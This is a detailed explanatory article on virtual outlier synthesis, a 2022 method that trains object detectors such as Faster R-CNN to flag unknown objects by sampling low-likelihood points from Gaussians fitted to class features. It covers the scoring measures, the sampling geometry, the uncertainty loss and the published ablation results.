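# Virtual outlier synthesis in object detectors: training on sampled feature-space outliers to recognise unknown objects

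## Why detectors misname unknown objects, and what was tried before 2022

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) trains an object detector to flag objects that belong to none of the classes in its training labels. An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a confidence and a class name from a fixed list. An object is in-distribution (ID) if its class is on the list and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unknown, if it isn't. Four researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published the method in 2022. Because nobody can collect pictures of everything that might appear on a road, they generated artificial examples of unknown objects inside the network and trained the detector to tell these from the known classes.

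The motivating example in *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a picture of a moose, which a detector labelled "pedestrian" with high confidence. The detector was a Faster R-CNN, a standard model, trained on BDD100K, a large driving dataset with labels for ten classes: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a deer with the same label. Detectors for laser scans make similar mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes one that labelled a bike rack a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86, and a signboard a pedestrian with 0.74. Mistaking a moose for a pedestrian may do little harm, since a car should probably brake for either, but mistaking a bike rack for a pedestrian could make the car brake hard for no reason.

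### From image to label

The detector's design comes from *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). It works in two stages, and the moose has to pass both.

The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that turns the pixels into a coarser grid of feature vectors. In the original set-up, this grid has about 2,400 positions. A small network, the region proposal network, then slides over the grid and evaluates nine reference boxes at each position (three sizes in three shapes), or about 21,600 boxes per image. For each box, it outputs a correction to the coordinates and an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether the box holds an object or background. The best-scoring boxes become proposals, which go on to the second stage. Ren and colleagues needed only 300 per image.

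For each proposal the second stage cuts the matching patch out of the feature grid and resamples it to a fixed size, so that a distant cyclist and a nearby bus give arrays of the same shape. Further layers compress this array into a single vector, the object feature, which has 1,024 numbers in the detector of Du and colleagues. Two small layers read it. One refines the box. The other multiplies the object feature by a matrix of learned weights and returns one number per class, the logit, with an extra output for background. Call the object feature h and the logit of class k f_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

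p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The detector reports the class with the largest p_k, and that probability is its confidence.

### Confidence far from the training data

The softmax probabilities must add up to one, so the softmax divides that total among the available labels however odd the object is. Training places the boundaries between classes where they separate the labelled examples, and each empty part of the feature space falls to whichever class lies on that side of the boundary. As *Right-Sizing Confidence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains, an outlier that lands in one of these empty areas gets the label of that class even if every real example is far away.

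*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in some class tends to 100%. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance. The softmax exponentiates those gaps, which pushes the confidence towards 100%. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical coefficients in that last region, and identical coefficients would be very unlikely in a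 trained network.

A detector's confidence can rise quickly as a feature vector gets longer. In a detector with two classes, if the pedestrian logit is 1 higher than the car logit, the softmax assigns pedestrian a probability of 73%. If the last layer has no constant term, multiplying the feature vector by five increases the gap to 5 and the probability to 99.3%, even though the new vector may be far from any pedestrian in the training set.

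Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature" before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect further from the training data. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, an older kind of classifier whose outputs fade with distance from the training points. Far from the data, these networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so not all classifiers are overconfident there.

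The theorem shows that nothing in the architecture lowers confidence with distance from the training data, and ordinary training on labelled objects does not teach the network to do so. The theorem does not by itself explain why the detector misnames the moose, because pixel values have an upper limit and so no photograph lies arbitrarily far out, as Hein and colleagues point out. Du and colleagues illustrate the milder and more relevant case with three clusters of points in a plane. A plain three-way softmax classifier separates the clusters well but is overconfident across the empty areas far from all three.

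### Misnamed objects and missed objects

Besides mislabelling an unknown object such as a moose, a detector can fail to return a box for it at all. The way the region proposal network is trained makes this a real risk. Ren and colleagues define objectness as belonging to one of a set of object classes rather than to the background, and the set contains only the labelled classes. During training, a reference box counts as a positive example if its overlap with a labelled box (the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover) is above 0.7, or is higher than that of any other reference box. It counts as a negative example if its overlap with every labelled box is below 0.3. A billboard or a stray dog in a training image has no label, so the boxes around it are used as negative examples. The network can therefore learn to ignore unlabelled objects, including ones that matter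 for safety. Even if the network proposes a box for an unknown object, the second stage may classify it as background, and the detector will again return no box.

Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, note that either failure can be dangerous for a self-driving car, and that different lines of research address them. Work on OOD detection for object detectors takes the boxes as given and asks whether each holds a known object. Open-set detection also tries to find the unknown objects. VOS belongs to the first line of work. Du and colleagues say they aim to ensure that whatever the detector boxes really is an ID object, and they leave drawing boxes around unknown objects out of scope. This choice matters a good deal when interpreting the evidence on how many unknown objects never get a box.

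### Scores and measures

Rejecting a misnamed object requires a score that differs between known and unknown objects, and a threshold on that score. The obvious score, the detector's confidence (its largest softmax probability), separates them poorly for the reasons above.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues applied to OOD detection in 2020, uses the same logits differently:

E = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

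Energy is lower for objects that resemble the known classes. For logits of 8, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the leading class 99.9% and the energy is about −8. Subtracting 6 from each logit leaves the softmax unchanged, because it depends only on the gaps between logits, but raises the energy to about −2. The overall size of the logits may therefore reveal an unfamiliar object when the softmax does not.

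If exp(f_k) is proportional to the joint likelihood of the object and class k, then the sum over classes is proportional to the likelihood of the object itself, and low energy indicates a common sort of object. Energy often helps in practice, but ordinary training does not force it to track likelihood, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the usual classification loss unchanged.

A different approach measures where the object feature lies. The Mahalanobis distance from class k is

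d_k = √[(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)]

where μ_k is the mean feature of the class and Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) is the covariance, which records how far the features spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. In effect it counts standard deviations. If features typically vary by 10 units along one axis and by 1 along another, and the axes are independent, then a point 10 units out along the wide axis has a distance of 1, while a point only 3 units out along the narrow axis has a distance of 3. The Mahalanobis score of an object depends on its distance from the nearest class.

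Whichever score they use, researchers mostly report two figures for how well it separates known from unknown objects. One is FPR95, the share of detections on OOD images that pass as known when the threshold keeps 95% of the ID detections. In his doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) defines it as the fraction of OOD inputs whose score exceeds a threshold λ, with λ set so that most ID inputs exceed it. "Positive" here means "judged known", so a false positive is an unknown object that passes as known, and a lower FPR95 is better. For example, a detector might make 100 detections of known objects and 80 detections on images that contain only unknown ones. If the threshold that passes 95 of the 100 also passes 40 of the 80, FPR95 is 40/80, or 50%. Setting the threshold requires only known objects, which a carmaker has plenty of.

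The denominator of FPR95 counts only detections, so if the same detector had missed another 200 unknown objects entirely, its FPR95 would still be 50%. Ammar and colleagues criticise FPR95 because it does not measure whether the detector can locate unknown objects.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID detection gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen OOD one. If two known objects score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the known object scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Random scoring would give 50% on average.

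Neither figure measures how well the detector still detects known objects, so papers also report mean average precision (mAP) on the known classes. For each class, one ranks the detections by confidence and marks as correct those whose boxes match a labelled object of that class closely enough. One then averages the precision as one goes down the list and recovers more of the objects, and mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes. A method that recognised every unknown object but missed half the pedestrians would have a lower mAP.

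### What was available by 2021

The remedies that took the least computation computed scores from an already trained detector. They included the largest softmax probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN (2018), which combines a high temperature with a small change to the input image that widens the difference between known and unknown. These methods came from image classification, and some could not be fully applied to detection. ODIN and the original Mahalanobis method use a gradient to compute their change to the image, but cropping regions from the feature grid interrupts that gradient, so Du and colleagues set the change to zero for both. All such scores also depend on a feature space that was not trained to account for unknown objects. Hein and colleagues argued from their theorem that no post-processing of the softmax could be enough, and that one had to change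 the training or add a generative model.

Several groups working on detectors used approximate Bayesian methods such as Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs the network many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. Du notes in his thesis that the repeated passes require a lot of computation on larger models and datasets. This is a serious drawback for a car that has to process a stream of camera frames.

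Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2019, adds real images from outside the known classes to training, so that the network learns to give them uncertain predictions. It is a strong method, and VOS was later compared against it. But it requires a sufficiently diverse set of outliers, with everything that belongs to a known class removed. This filtering is tedious for a detector whose classes include "person" and "car", because people and cars appear in the background of photographs of nearly anything.

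Hein and colleagues tried a similar method with noise in place of collected images. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred them all. Training on these images alone left the classifier highly confident on some similar images, so they searched around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and trained on that instead. Confidence then fell on unrelated real images as well. However, their experiments used classifiers for small pictures of digits and single objects. Street scenes are harder because known and unknown objects appear in the same image.

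In 2021, Joseph and colleagues took outliers from the detector's own proposals. Their system for open-world detection, in which a detector learns new classes over time, selected the proposals that matched no labelled object and treated those with the highest objectness scores as unknown objects. These examples come from real scenes and need no extra labelling, but Ammar and colleagues object that the system also needed some labelled unknown objects for calibration, which weakens that advantage. Proposals that match no labelled object can also contain part of one. For example, a box that covers a quarter of a car has an overlap of 0.25 with the labelled box and so counts as a negative. Du and colleagues found such negative proposals too close to the known classes to serve well as outliers. However, the variant they tested and credited to Joseph and colleagues picks proposals with a high background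 probability, whereas the original picked those with high objectness.

The remaining option was to generate the outliers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used one to produce OOD images for a classifier, which learned to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) used the same approach for road users, and claimed to need no outside dataset and no extra computation at run time. The weak point is the generator, which is hard to train. When Du and colleagues applied the idea to a detector, they generated colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, each made of 30,000 numbers that must fit together for the picture to resemble anything. They moved the synthesis to the object feature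 that the classifier takes as input, which has 1,024 numbers.

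## Fitting Gaussians to object features and sampling outliers (2022)

During training, VOS collects the features of labelled objects such as cars and pedestrians, fits a normal distribution to each class, and draws points from the outer part of each distribution. These points, called virtual outliers, serve as artificial unknown objects.

### Means, covariance and queues

Du and colleagues assume that the object features of class k follow a class-conditional Gaussian, N(μ_k, Σ). This is a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions with its own mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The estimates are

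μ_k = (1/N_k) × [sum of h_i over the objects i of class k]

Σ = (1/N) × [sum of (h_i − μ_k)(h_i − μ_k)ᵀ over all objects i, with k the class of object i]

where h_i is the feature of object i, N_k is the number of objects in class k and N is the total.

Suppose a feature had one number instead of 1,024, two cars had the values 4 and 6, and two pedestrians had 9 and 13. The class means are 5 and 11. Each car differs from its class mean by 1 and each pedestrian by 2, so the shared variance is (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5. A Gaussian with this variance is too wide for the cars, whose own variance is 1, and too narrow for the pedestrians, whose own variance is 4.

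Each training update changes the features, and recomputing them for the whole dataset every time would be far too slow. Du and colleagues therefore keep a queue of recent features for each class. Each new feature replaces an old one, and they compute the means and shared covariance from these queues. Each queue holds 1,000 features for Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, and 300 for BDD100K, because some of its classes have few labelled boxes. Using the same queue size for every class also stops the most common classes, such as cars, from dominating the covariance.

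Sampling begins only two-thirds of the way through training, because Du and colleagues found that earlier features separate the classes too poorly for a useful fit. The open-source library pytorch-ood, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, adapts the script they released for image classifiers. In this version, sampling also does not start until every class's queue is full, so a single rare class can delay it.

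### Why features, and why one covariance

Features are easier to model than pixels, partly because there are fewer of them. A covariance matrix for 1,024 feature values has about 525,000 distinct entries, while one for the 30,000 values of a small colour picture would have 450 million. Features are also better organised, because training has already pushed objects of the same class together. The paper's two-dimensional map of the VOC features shows fairly distinct clusters. A single Gaussian is a plausible rough description of such a cluster, but would be a very poor description of all photographs of cars. Fitting a Gaussian only requires computing averages, so there is no generator to train.

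The drawback is that a virtual outlier has no image behind it, so one can't check by eye whether it resembles a moose, a damaged car or no recognisable object.

Du and colleagues do not explain why the classes share a covariance, but a shortage of data would justify it. A covariance estimated from n features has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 directions. With 300 features, a separate matrix for each BDD100K class would have zero variance in at least 725 of the 1,024 directions. With 1,000 features, there would still be at least 25 such directions. Pooling the classes gives 3,000 features for BDD100K and 20,000 for VOC.

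A shared covariance also suits the detector's last layer. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the term −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h. If two classes have the same Σ, this term cancels when their log densities are subtracted, leaving a linear function of h plus a constant. The difference between two of the layer's logits has the same form.

### The sampling rule

A draw v from the Gaussian of class k counts as a virtual outlier if its probability density is below a small threshold ε:

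(2π)^(−m/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ d_k(v)²) < ε

Here m is 1,024, |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance, and d_k(v) is the Mahalanobis distance of v from its own class mean. Only d_k(v) varies between draws, so the least likely draw is the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance.

A density threshold is hard to set by hand in 1,024 dimensions, so Du and colleagues draw 10,000 points per class, rank them by likelihood, and set ε from the t-th smallest value. They use t = 1 throughout, so ε depends only on the least likely of the 10,000 points.

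Their account of t isn't quite consistent. In the text, t is a rank that sets the threshold, but a table caption, which Du kept in his thesis, defines it as the number of outliers selected per class. The code reconciles the two. In the instructions published with it, Du, Wang and colleagues explain that the number of draws and the number selected together approximate the likelihood threshold. The pytorch-ood version keeps the t least likely points, which are those at or below the t-th smallest likelihood. With t = 1, each training step gets one virtual outlier per class, or 20 for VOC and ten for BDD100K.

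The outlier already has the form of an object feature, so it skips most of the detector, including the backbone and proposal generation. The program multiplies it by the weights of the last layer to get its logits, f(v) = Wᵀv, and uses these to train the uncertainty head.

### How far out the outliers lie

According to Du and colleagues, a sufficiently small ε places the outliers "near class boundary". The sampling rule alone determines how far out they are, whatever the shape of the real features, because the program draws the points from the fitted Gaussian and ranks them by the same Gaussian. The arithmetic in this part does not come from the paper.

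The squared Mahalanobis distance of a draw is the sum of 1,024 squared standard normal numbers, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum therefore has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. A typical draw lies at a Mahalanobis distance of √1,024 = 32 from the class mean.

The least likely of 10,000 draws has a squared distance near 1,200, almost four standard deviations above the average. Its distance is about 34.6, only 8% more than the typical 32. The most central draw lies at about 29.4. All 10,000 points therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, and the virtual outlier comes from the shell's outer edge.

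A point can have a far lower likelihood than its neighbours even when it is only slightly further from the mean. Between squared distances of 1,024 and 1,200, for example, the Gaussian density falls by a factor of e^88, or about 10^38, while the distance itself grows by only about 8%.

Two-dimensional pictures make the sampled outliers look more extreme than they are. In two dimensions, a typical draw lies about 1.4 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 4.3 from it, well clear of the cluster. In the detector's 1,024 dimensions, taking the least likely of 10,000 draws produces much milder outliers.

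Calling the outliers "near class boundary" is reasonable if the boundary is the outer edge of one class's own cloud, at least for the fitted cloud, but the geometry does not support it if the boundary is the border between two classes. Suppose the car and truck means are 10 standard deviations apart, with the border halfway between. An outlier's extra distance is spread over all 1,024 directions, so its position along the line from car to truck varies with a standard deviation of only about 1.08, against 1 for an ordinary draw. Only about two car outliers in a million would reach the border.

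As evidence, Du and colleagues map the VOC class "person" with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. The virtual outliers appear around the rim of the cluster. But UMAP is designed mainly to keep neighbouring points together and can distort distances, so we can't judge from the map how far outside the cluster the outliers lie.

The same arithmetic applies to the logits, because each logit depends on the position of v along a single direction in feature space. If the car logit has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary draws from the car Gaussian, it has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of only about 1.08 among the selected outliers, each of which is the most extreme of 10,000 draws.

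If real car features followed the fitted Gaussian exactly, their logits would be almost impossible to tell from those of the virtual outliers, and the uncertainty head would have very little to learn from. Any useful signal would therefore have to come mainly from how real features differ from the Gaussian.

The shared covariance is one source of such differences. Suppose the variances from the example with cars and pedestrians held in every direction. The shared variance is 2.5 times that of the cars, so the car outlier has a squared distance of 3,000 when measured by the cars' own spread. Its distance from the mean is therefore 55, compared with 32 for a typical car, which makes it a real outlier. For pedestrians, the shared variance is 0.625 times their own, so the squared distance is 750 and the "outlier" lies at 27, closer to the mean than a typical pedestrian. The mismatch between classes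 would matter far more than the choice of the least likely point, and it would help some classes while hurting others.

### Whether the Gaussian fits

Estimating a matrix with 525,000 distinct entries from 3,000 BDD100K features is possible but imprecise. According to random matrix theory, even if the features were independent and the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.17 to 2.5. With the 20,000 features for VOC, the range would be about 0.6 to 1.5. The real errors are probably larger because objects from the same street scene are not independent.

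The fitted density is therefore a poor guide to which real objects are unusual. Measured with the fitted covariance, the 3,000 queued features have, by construction, an average squared distance of exactly 1,024 from their class means. New features from the same true Gaussian, not used in the estimate, would average about 1,570, so an ordinary new car would look less likely than the virtual outlier at 1,200. Measured with the true covariance, the outliers would still average about 1,200 and new cars about 1,024. But the mismatch under the fitted covariance is a reason not to take the phrase "low-likelihood region" at face value for BDD100K.

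pytorch-ood's version of the classifier script adds 0.0001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance. This guarantees a little variance in every direction, without which the sampling can fail. The detector probably needed something similar in at least one experiment, because Du and colleagues report results with queues of 50 features for each of the 20 VOC classes, and the covariance then has variance in at most 980 of the 1,024 directions.

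The added term prevents the failure but has a side effect. If one of the 1,024 numbers is zero for every object in the queues, the program treats it as having a standard deviation of 0.01. A meaningless deviation of 0.03 in this number then adds as much to a draw's squared distance as a deviation of three standard deviations in a number that describes the object.

Features that have passed through a ReLU can be expected to be zero often. Du and colleagues don't state whether theirs have, and the classifier script doesn't show what the detector does. A ReLU would be usual in such a layer, though, and would make the Gaussian clearly wrong as a description of the features. For example, a feature that is 0 for 80% of the cars and 2 for the other 20% has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation gives a negative value 31% of the time, but a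 ReLU never outputs one. If many of the 1,024 features behaved like this, every draw, even one of average likelihood, would contain hundreds of impossible values.

That might help the method, given how little the selection step contributes. Training could adjust the last layer so that impossible combinations of features give different logits from possible ones. The uncertainty head might then learn to recognise Gaussian samples rather than unfamiliar objects, and whether this carries over to a real unfamiliar object, such as a moose, has to be tested. Plain Gaussian noise, with no fitting to the classes, came within three points of VOS in AUROC on VOC, which points in this direction.

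Later work on image classifiers dropped the Gaussian. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, a follow-up with code from the same laboratory, makes no assumption about how the known features are distributed. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) object that existing methods produce outliers with too little variety because they either assume too much about the known data or sample only near decision boundaries. The lack of variety is consistent with VOS's thin shell, where all the outliers of a class lie at nearly the same distance from the mean. It is more doubtful that VOS samples near decision boundaries, for the reasons above.

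Li and Zhang's remedy is to search deliberately for outliers between classes. They start halfway between two neighbouring classes and move in steps, generating each outlier from the last and favouring places far from the known features of both classes. They reject any point that is too similar to a known class. Their outliers cover a wider range of distances from the known data than those of VOS. They report better detection than with VOS on standard image-classification benchmarks, but did not test object detectors.

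### What changes with t, the queue and the layer

Du and colleagues tested their settings for t and the queue size on VOC, using VOC validation images with added speckle noise, which makes them grainy, as OOD data. These images contain people, cars and other known objects, so the tests measure how well the detector distinguishes clean known objects from noisy ones. Using separate data for tuning is good practice, but the settings that work best for noise may not work best for unknown objects such as a moose.

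It is also unclear how separate the tuning and test data were. In the instructions published with their code, Du and colleagues describe their OpenImages splits as "used in our paper for hyperparameter tuning", but OpenImages is also one of the two sources of test images for the main results. The description may be loose wording, but it conflicts with the paper's footnote about speckle noise.

The results for t were as follows.

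| t | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | mAP on known classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.69 | 83.41 | 48.7 |
| 2 | 57.96 | 82.31 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 69.72 | 80.86 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 57.57 | 78.66 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 60.12 | 79.53 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 76.25 | 74.33 | 47.2 |

Du and colleagues conclude that a small t works well, and t = 1 does have the best FPR95 and AUROC. This is probably not because its outliers are more extreme. The tenth least likely of 10,000 draws has a squared distance of about 1,170, so it lies at a distance of 34.2, compared with 34.6 for the least likely. A difference of little more than 1% is unlikely to cause a loss of nine points in AUROC.

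The number of outliers is a better candidate. If t is the number kept, raising it from 1 to 10 increases the virtual outliers per step from 20 to 200. Pytorch-ood's version pools real features and virtual outliers in a single loss, so more outliers would carry more weight in it. Chance may also play a part, since FPR95 goes up and down as t rises and the table gives no standard deviations.

Storing more features per class in the queue generally improved detection of unknown objects, though not consistently. FPR95 fell from 68.42% with 50 features per class to 57.80% with 200 and 54.69% with 1,000, while AUROC rose from 77.04% to 80.20% and then 83.41%. However, 400 features gave a worse FPR95 than 200, at 66.85%, and 800 gave the lowest, at 51.43%. Accuracy on the known classes stayed between 48.5% and 48.9% mAP.

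These figures give a rough idea of how much the short BDD100K queues might lower AUROC. Their 3,000 features correspond to 150 per class on VOC. The nearest sizes that Du and colleagues tested, 100 and 200, both had an AUROC of about 80%, about three points lower than with 1,000. They report no test of queue size on BDD100K itself.

Du and colleagues compared sampling outliers in the usual object feature with sampling them one layer earlier, where the feature also has 1,024 numbers. They tested both on real unknown objects from the photograph collection MS-COCO. On VOC, moving to the earlier layer raised FPR95 from 47.53% to 50.24%, an increase smaller than the standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs of the standard method. On BDD100K, FPR95 rose from 44.27% to 49.66%, against a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and mAP fell from 31.3% to 30.6%. Du and colleagues attribute the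 later layer's advantage to features that separate the classes better.

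## Training an uncertainty head on the sampled outliers (2022)

Once sampling has begun, each training step uses the feature vectors of real objects and one virtual outlier per class. VOS reduces each vector to a single number, its energy, and trains a small network, the uncertainty head, to predict from that number whether the vector came from a real object. The detector continues its usual training in classifying objects and placing boxes at the same time.

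### From logits to a probability

For a vector with logits f_1 to f_K, one for each known class, Du and colleagues define the energy as

E = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k)

This is the energy score with a learned weight w_k for each class. A weight of 3 has the same effect as adding log 3, or about 1.1, to that class's logit. The weights affect only the energy, because the softmax used to classify the object still takes the original logits. pytorch-ood passes the weights through a ReLU to keep them from being negative, because the logarithm of a negative sum is undefined.

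The uncertainty head, φ, takes the energy as its only input, passes it through 512 hidden units with a ReLU, and outputs one number. The probability that the vector belongs to a known object is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

so a negative φ(E) means "probably known" and a positive one "probably unknown".

Du and colleagues derive their loss from a simple goal: real objects should have negative energy and virtual outliers positive energy. A loss that counts the errors is

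(share of outliers with E ≤ 0) + (share of real objects with E > 0)

The paper prints both inequalities the other way round. Its formula therefore counts correct decisions, and minimising it would train the detector to get them wrong. Du repeats the slip in his thesis. It has no practical effect, because the loss that they actually minimise has the right signs. That loss is a smooth substitute, needed because a count changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow:

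L_uncertainty = (average of −log(1 − p) over outliers) + (average of −log p over real objects)

For example, a detector might have two known classes, class weights of 1, and the straight line φ(E) = E + 3 in place of the trained network.

| | Logits | Energy | φ(E) | Probability of being known | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real object | 6, 1 | −6.01 | −3.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Virtual outlier | 0.5, 0.3 | −1.10 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

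The two losses add up to 0.19. If real objects and outliers always had the same energy, the head could do no better than assign both a probability of 0.5, and the total would be 1.39. The loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so an outlier with the real object's logits would add about 3.1 on its own.

Both energies in the example are negative, so a threshold of zero would accept the outlier. Negative energies are probably common, because the energy is positive only if the weighted exponentials add up to less than 1. With ten classes and unit weights, even logits that are all zero give an energy of −2.3. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) give a real case from image classification, in which a picture of a known kind had an energy of −11.19 and one from an unrelated dataset had an energy of −7.11. The head solves this problem by learning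 the threshold. In the example, the constant 3 moves it from zero to −3.

Du and colleagues originally used logistic regression here, which fits a straight line like the one in the example. They replaced it with the two-layer network in May 2022 and called the results "slightly better", according to a copy of their code's instructions on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A small gain is plausible, since the head receives only one number per object. The extra layer lets the head fit a curve, so it could, for example, treat both unusually high and unusually low energies as signs of an outlier, which a straight line can't do because it has only one cutoff.

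### The full loss and the test-time rule

The detector minimises

L_cls + L_loc + β · L_uncertainty

where L_cls is the usual loss for naming objects, L_loc is the loss for placing boxes, and β sets the weight of the new term. Du and colleagues use β = 0.1 for both Pascal VOC and BDD100K. They train for 18,000 steps on VOC and 90,000 on BDD100K, and the uncertainty loss is active for the last third. With one outlier per class at each step, the head sees about 120,000 virtual outliers on VOC and 300,000 on BDD100K.

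The detector samples no outliers at test time. It processes the image once and returns its boxes as usual, and the head computes p for each box from its logits. If p is at least γ, the detector treats the box as a known object and keeps its class name. Otherwise, it flags the box as unknown. The usual choice of γ lets 95% of known objects pass. The head adds very little computation because φ has only about 1,500 weights.

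If φ always rises with energy, as a straight line with a positive slope does, then ranking boxes by p gives the same order as ranking them by energy. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on this order, so the head would affect them only by shaping the energies during training. The evaluation commands on ecosyste.ms set an option called "energy", which suggests that the published figures may come from ranking boxes by energy directly.

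### Alternatives to the loss

Du and colleagues replaced parts of the loss one at a time and tested each version on unknown objects from MS-COCO. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Version | FPR95 | AUROC | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Squared hinge loss | 49.75 | 87.90 | 46.5 |
| VOC | Constant class weights | 51.59 | 88.64 | 48.9 |
| VOC | Extra class for outliers | 65.25 | 85.26 | 47.0 |
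| VOC | Full VOS | 47.53 | 88.70 | 48.9 |
| BDD100K | Squared hinge loss | 54.29 | 83.47 | 29.5 |
| BDD100K | Constant class weights | 49.25 | 85.35 | 30.9 |
| BDD100K | Extra class for outliers | 52.98 | 85.91 | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | Full VOS | 44.27 | 86.87 | 31.3 |

Full VOS has the best FPR95 and AUROC on both datasets, and no version has a higher mAP, but some of the gaps are small. Its FPR95 is 2.2 points lower than the hinge loss's on VOC, which is within the variation between runs of full VOS, and 10 points lower on BDD100K, which is well outside it. The AUROC of full VOS had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on VOC and 2.1 on BDD100K. The paper gives no standard deviations for the alternatives. Its main results use the same MS-COCO images, so if these comparisons guided the choice of loss, the main results slightly overstate the method's performance.

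The squared hinge loss comes from Liu and colleagues, who used it to train image classifiers on real outlier images. It has two margins, m_in and m_out:

(average of max(0, E − m_in)² over known images) + (average of max(0, m_out − E)² over outliers)

The loss penalises known images only if their energy is above m_in, and outliers only if theirs is below m_out. The margins are in units of energy, so they depend on the size of the logits and may need retuning for each network. Liu and colleagues tried three values for one margin and four for the other, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, but the energies themselves then failed to settle.

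The shape of the hinge loss may explain why it reduced mAP by about two points on both datasets. A known object whose energy is 10 above its margin adds 100 to the squared hinge loss, whereas an object 10 above the cut adds about 10 to the logistic loss in the worked example. A few odd objects could therefore dominate the hinge loss and disturb the classifier. The choice of margins could matter just as much, but Du and colleagues don't report theirs.

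The extra class did worst on VOC, with an FPR95 almost 18 points higher than that of full VOS. In this version, the classifier has to assign virtual outliers to an "outlier" class that competes with the known classes. Du and colleagues say this makes classification harder, which fits the lower mAP. The outliers also lie only slightly further from the class mean than ordinary draws, so a classifier that learns to label them as outliers will probably mislabel some real cars too. The uncertainty loss has more freedom because it can raise or lower all the logits together without changing the softmax.

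An extra class can work when the detector is trained on other kinds of outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) painted unusual objects into street scenes and trained detectors to recognise them as one additional class. The detectors could then also use this class to recognise real unknown objects. The poor result in the VOS experiment is therefore better read as a finding about virtual outliers than as evidence against extra classes in general.

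### What the class weights learn

Holding all class weights at 1 raised FPR95 by 4 points on VOC and 5 on BDD100K but barely changed AUROC on VOC. Du and colleagues argue that learned weights help because some classes have far more labelled objects than others. Their plot of the weights learned on BDD100K shows that the weights follow the number of training objects in each class.

This pattern may instead arise because VOS draws the same number of outliers from every class, while the real objects are mostly cars. Suppose 60% of the real objects are cars and 1% are motorcycles, each of the ten classes supplies a tenth of the outliers, and the outliers of each class look exactly like its real objects. The loss is then lowest when the head gives anything that looks like a car a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, of being known, and anything that looks like a motorcycle a probability of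 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or 9%. Raising the weight of common classes moves the probabilities in this direction, so the weights would follow class frequency even if the outliers carried no information about unfamiliar objects.

If this is part of what happens, a detector trained with VOS would be more likely to flag a real motorcycle as unknown than a real car. FPR95 would not reveal the problem, because its threshold may reject 5% of all known detections, and these could come mostly from the rare classes. The effect might still improve the benchmark figures if the detector tends to label unknown objects as rare classes. A breakdown of rejected known objects by class would show whether rare classes are rejected more often, but Du and colleagues don't report one.

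### Is the loss free of hyperparameters?

Du and colleagues call their loss "completely hyperparameter-free", and Du repeats the phrase in his thesis. A hyperparameter is a setting that the user chooses because training does not learn it. The claim is fair if it refers only to the two margins of the hinge loss, which φ makes unnecessary. The user still has to choose β and the training step at which to switch the loss on, and both affect the results.

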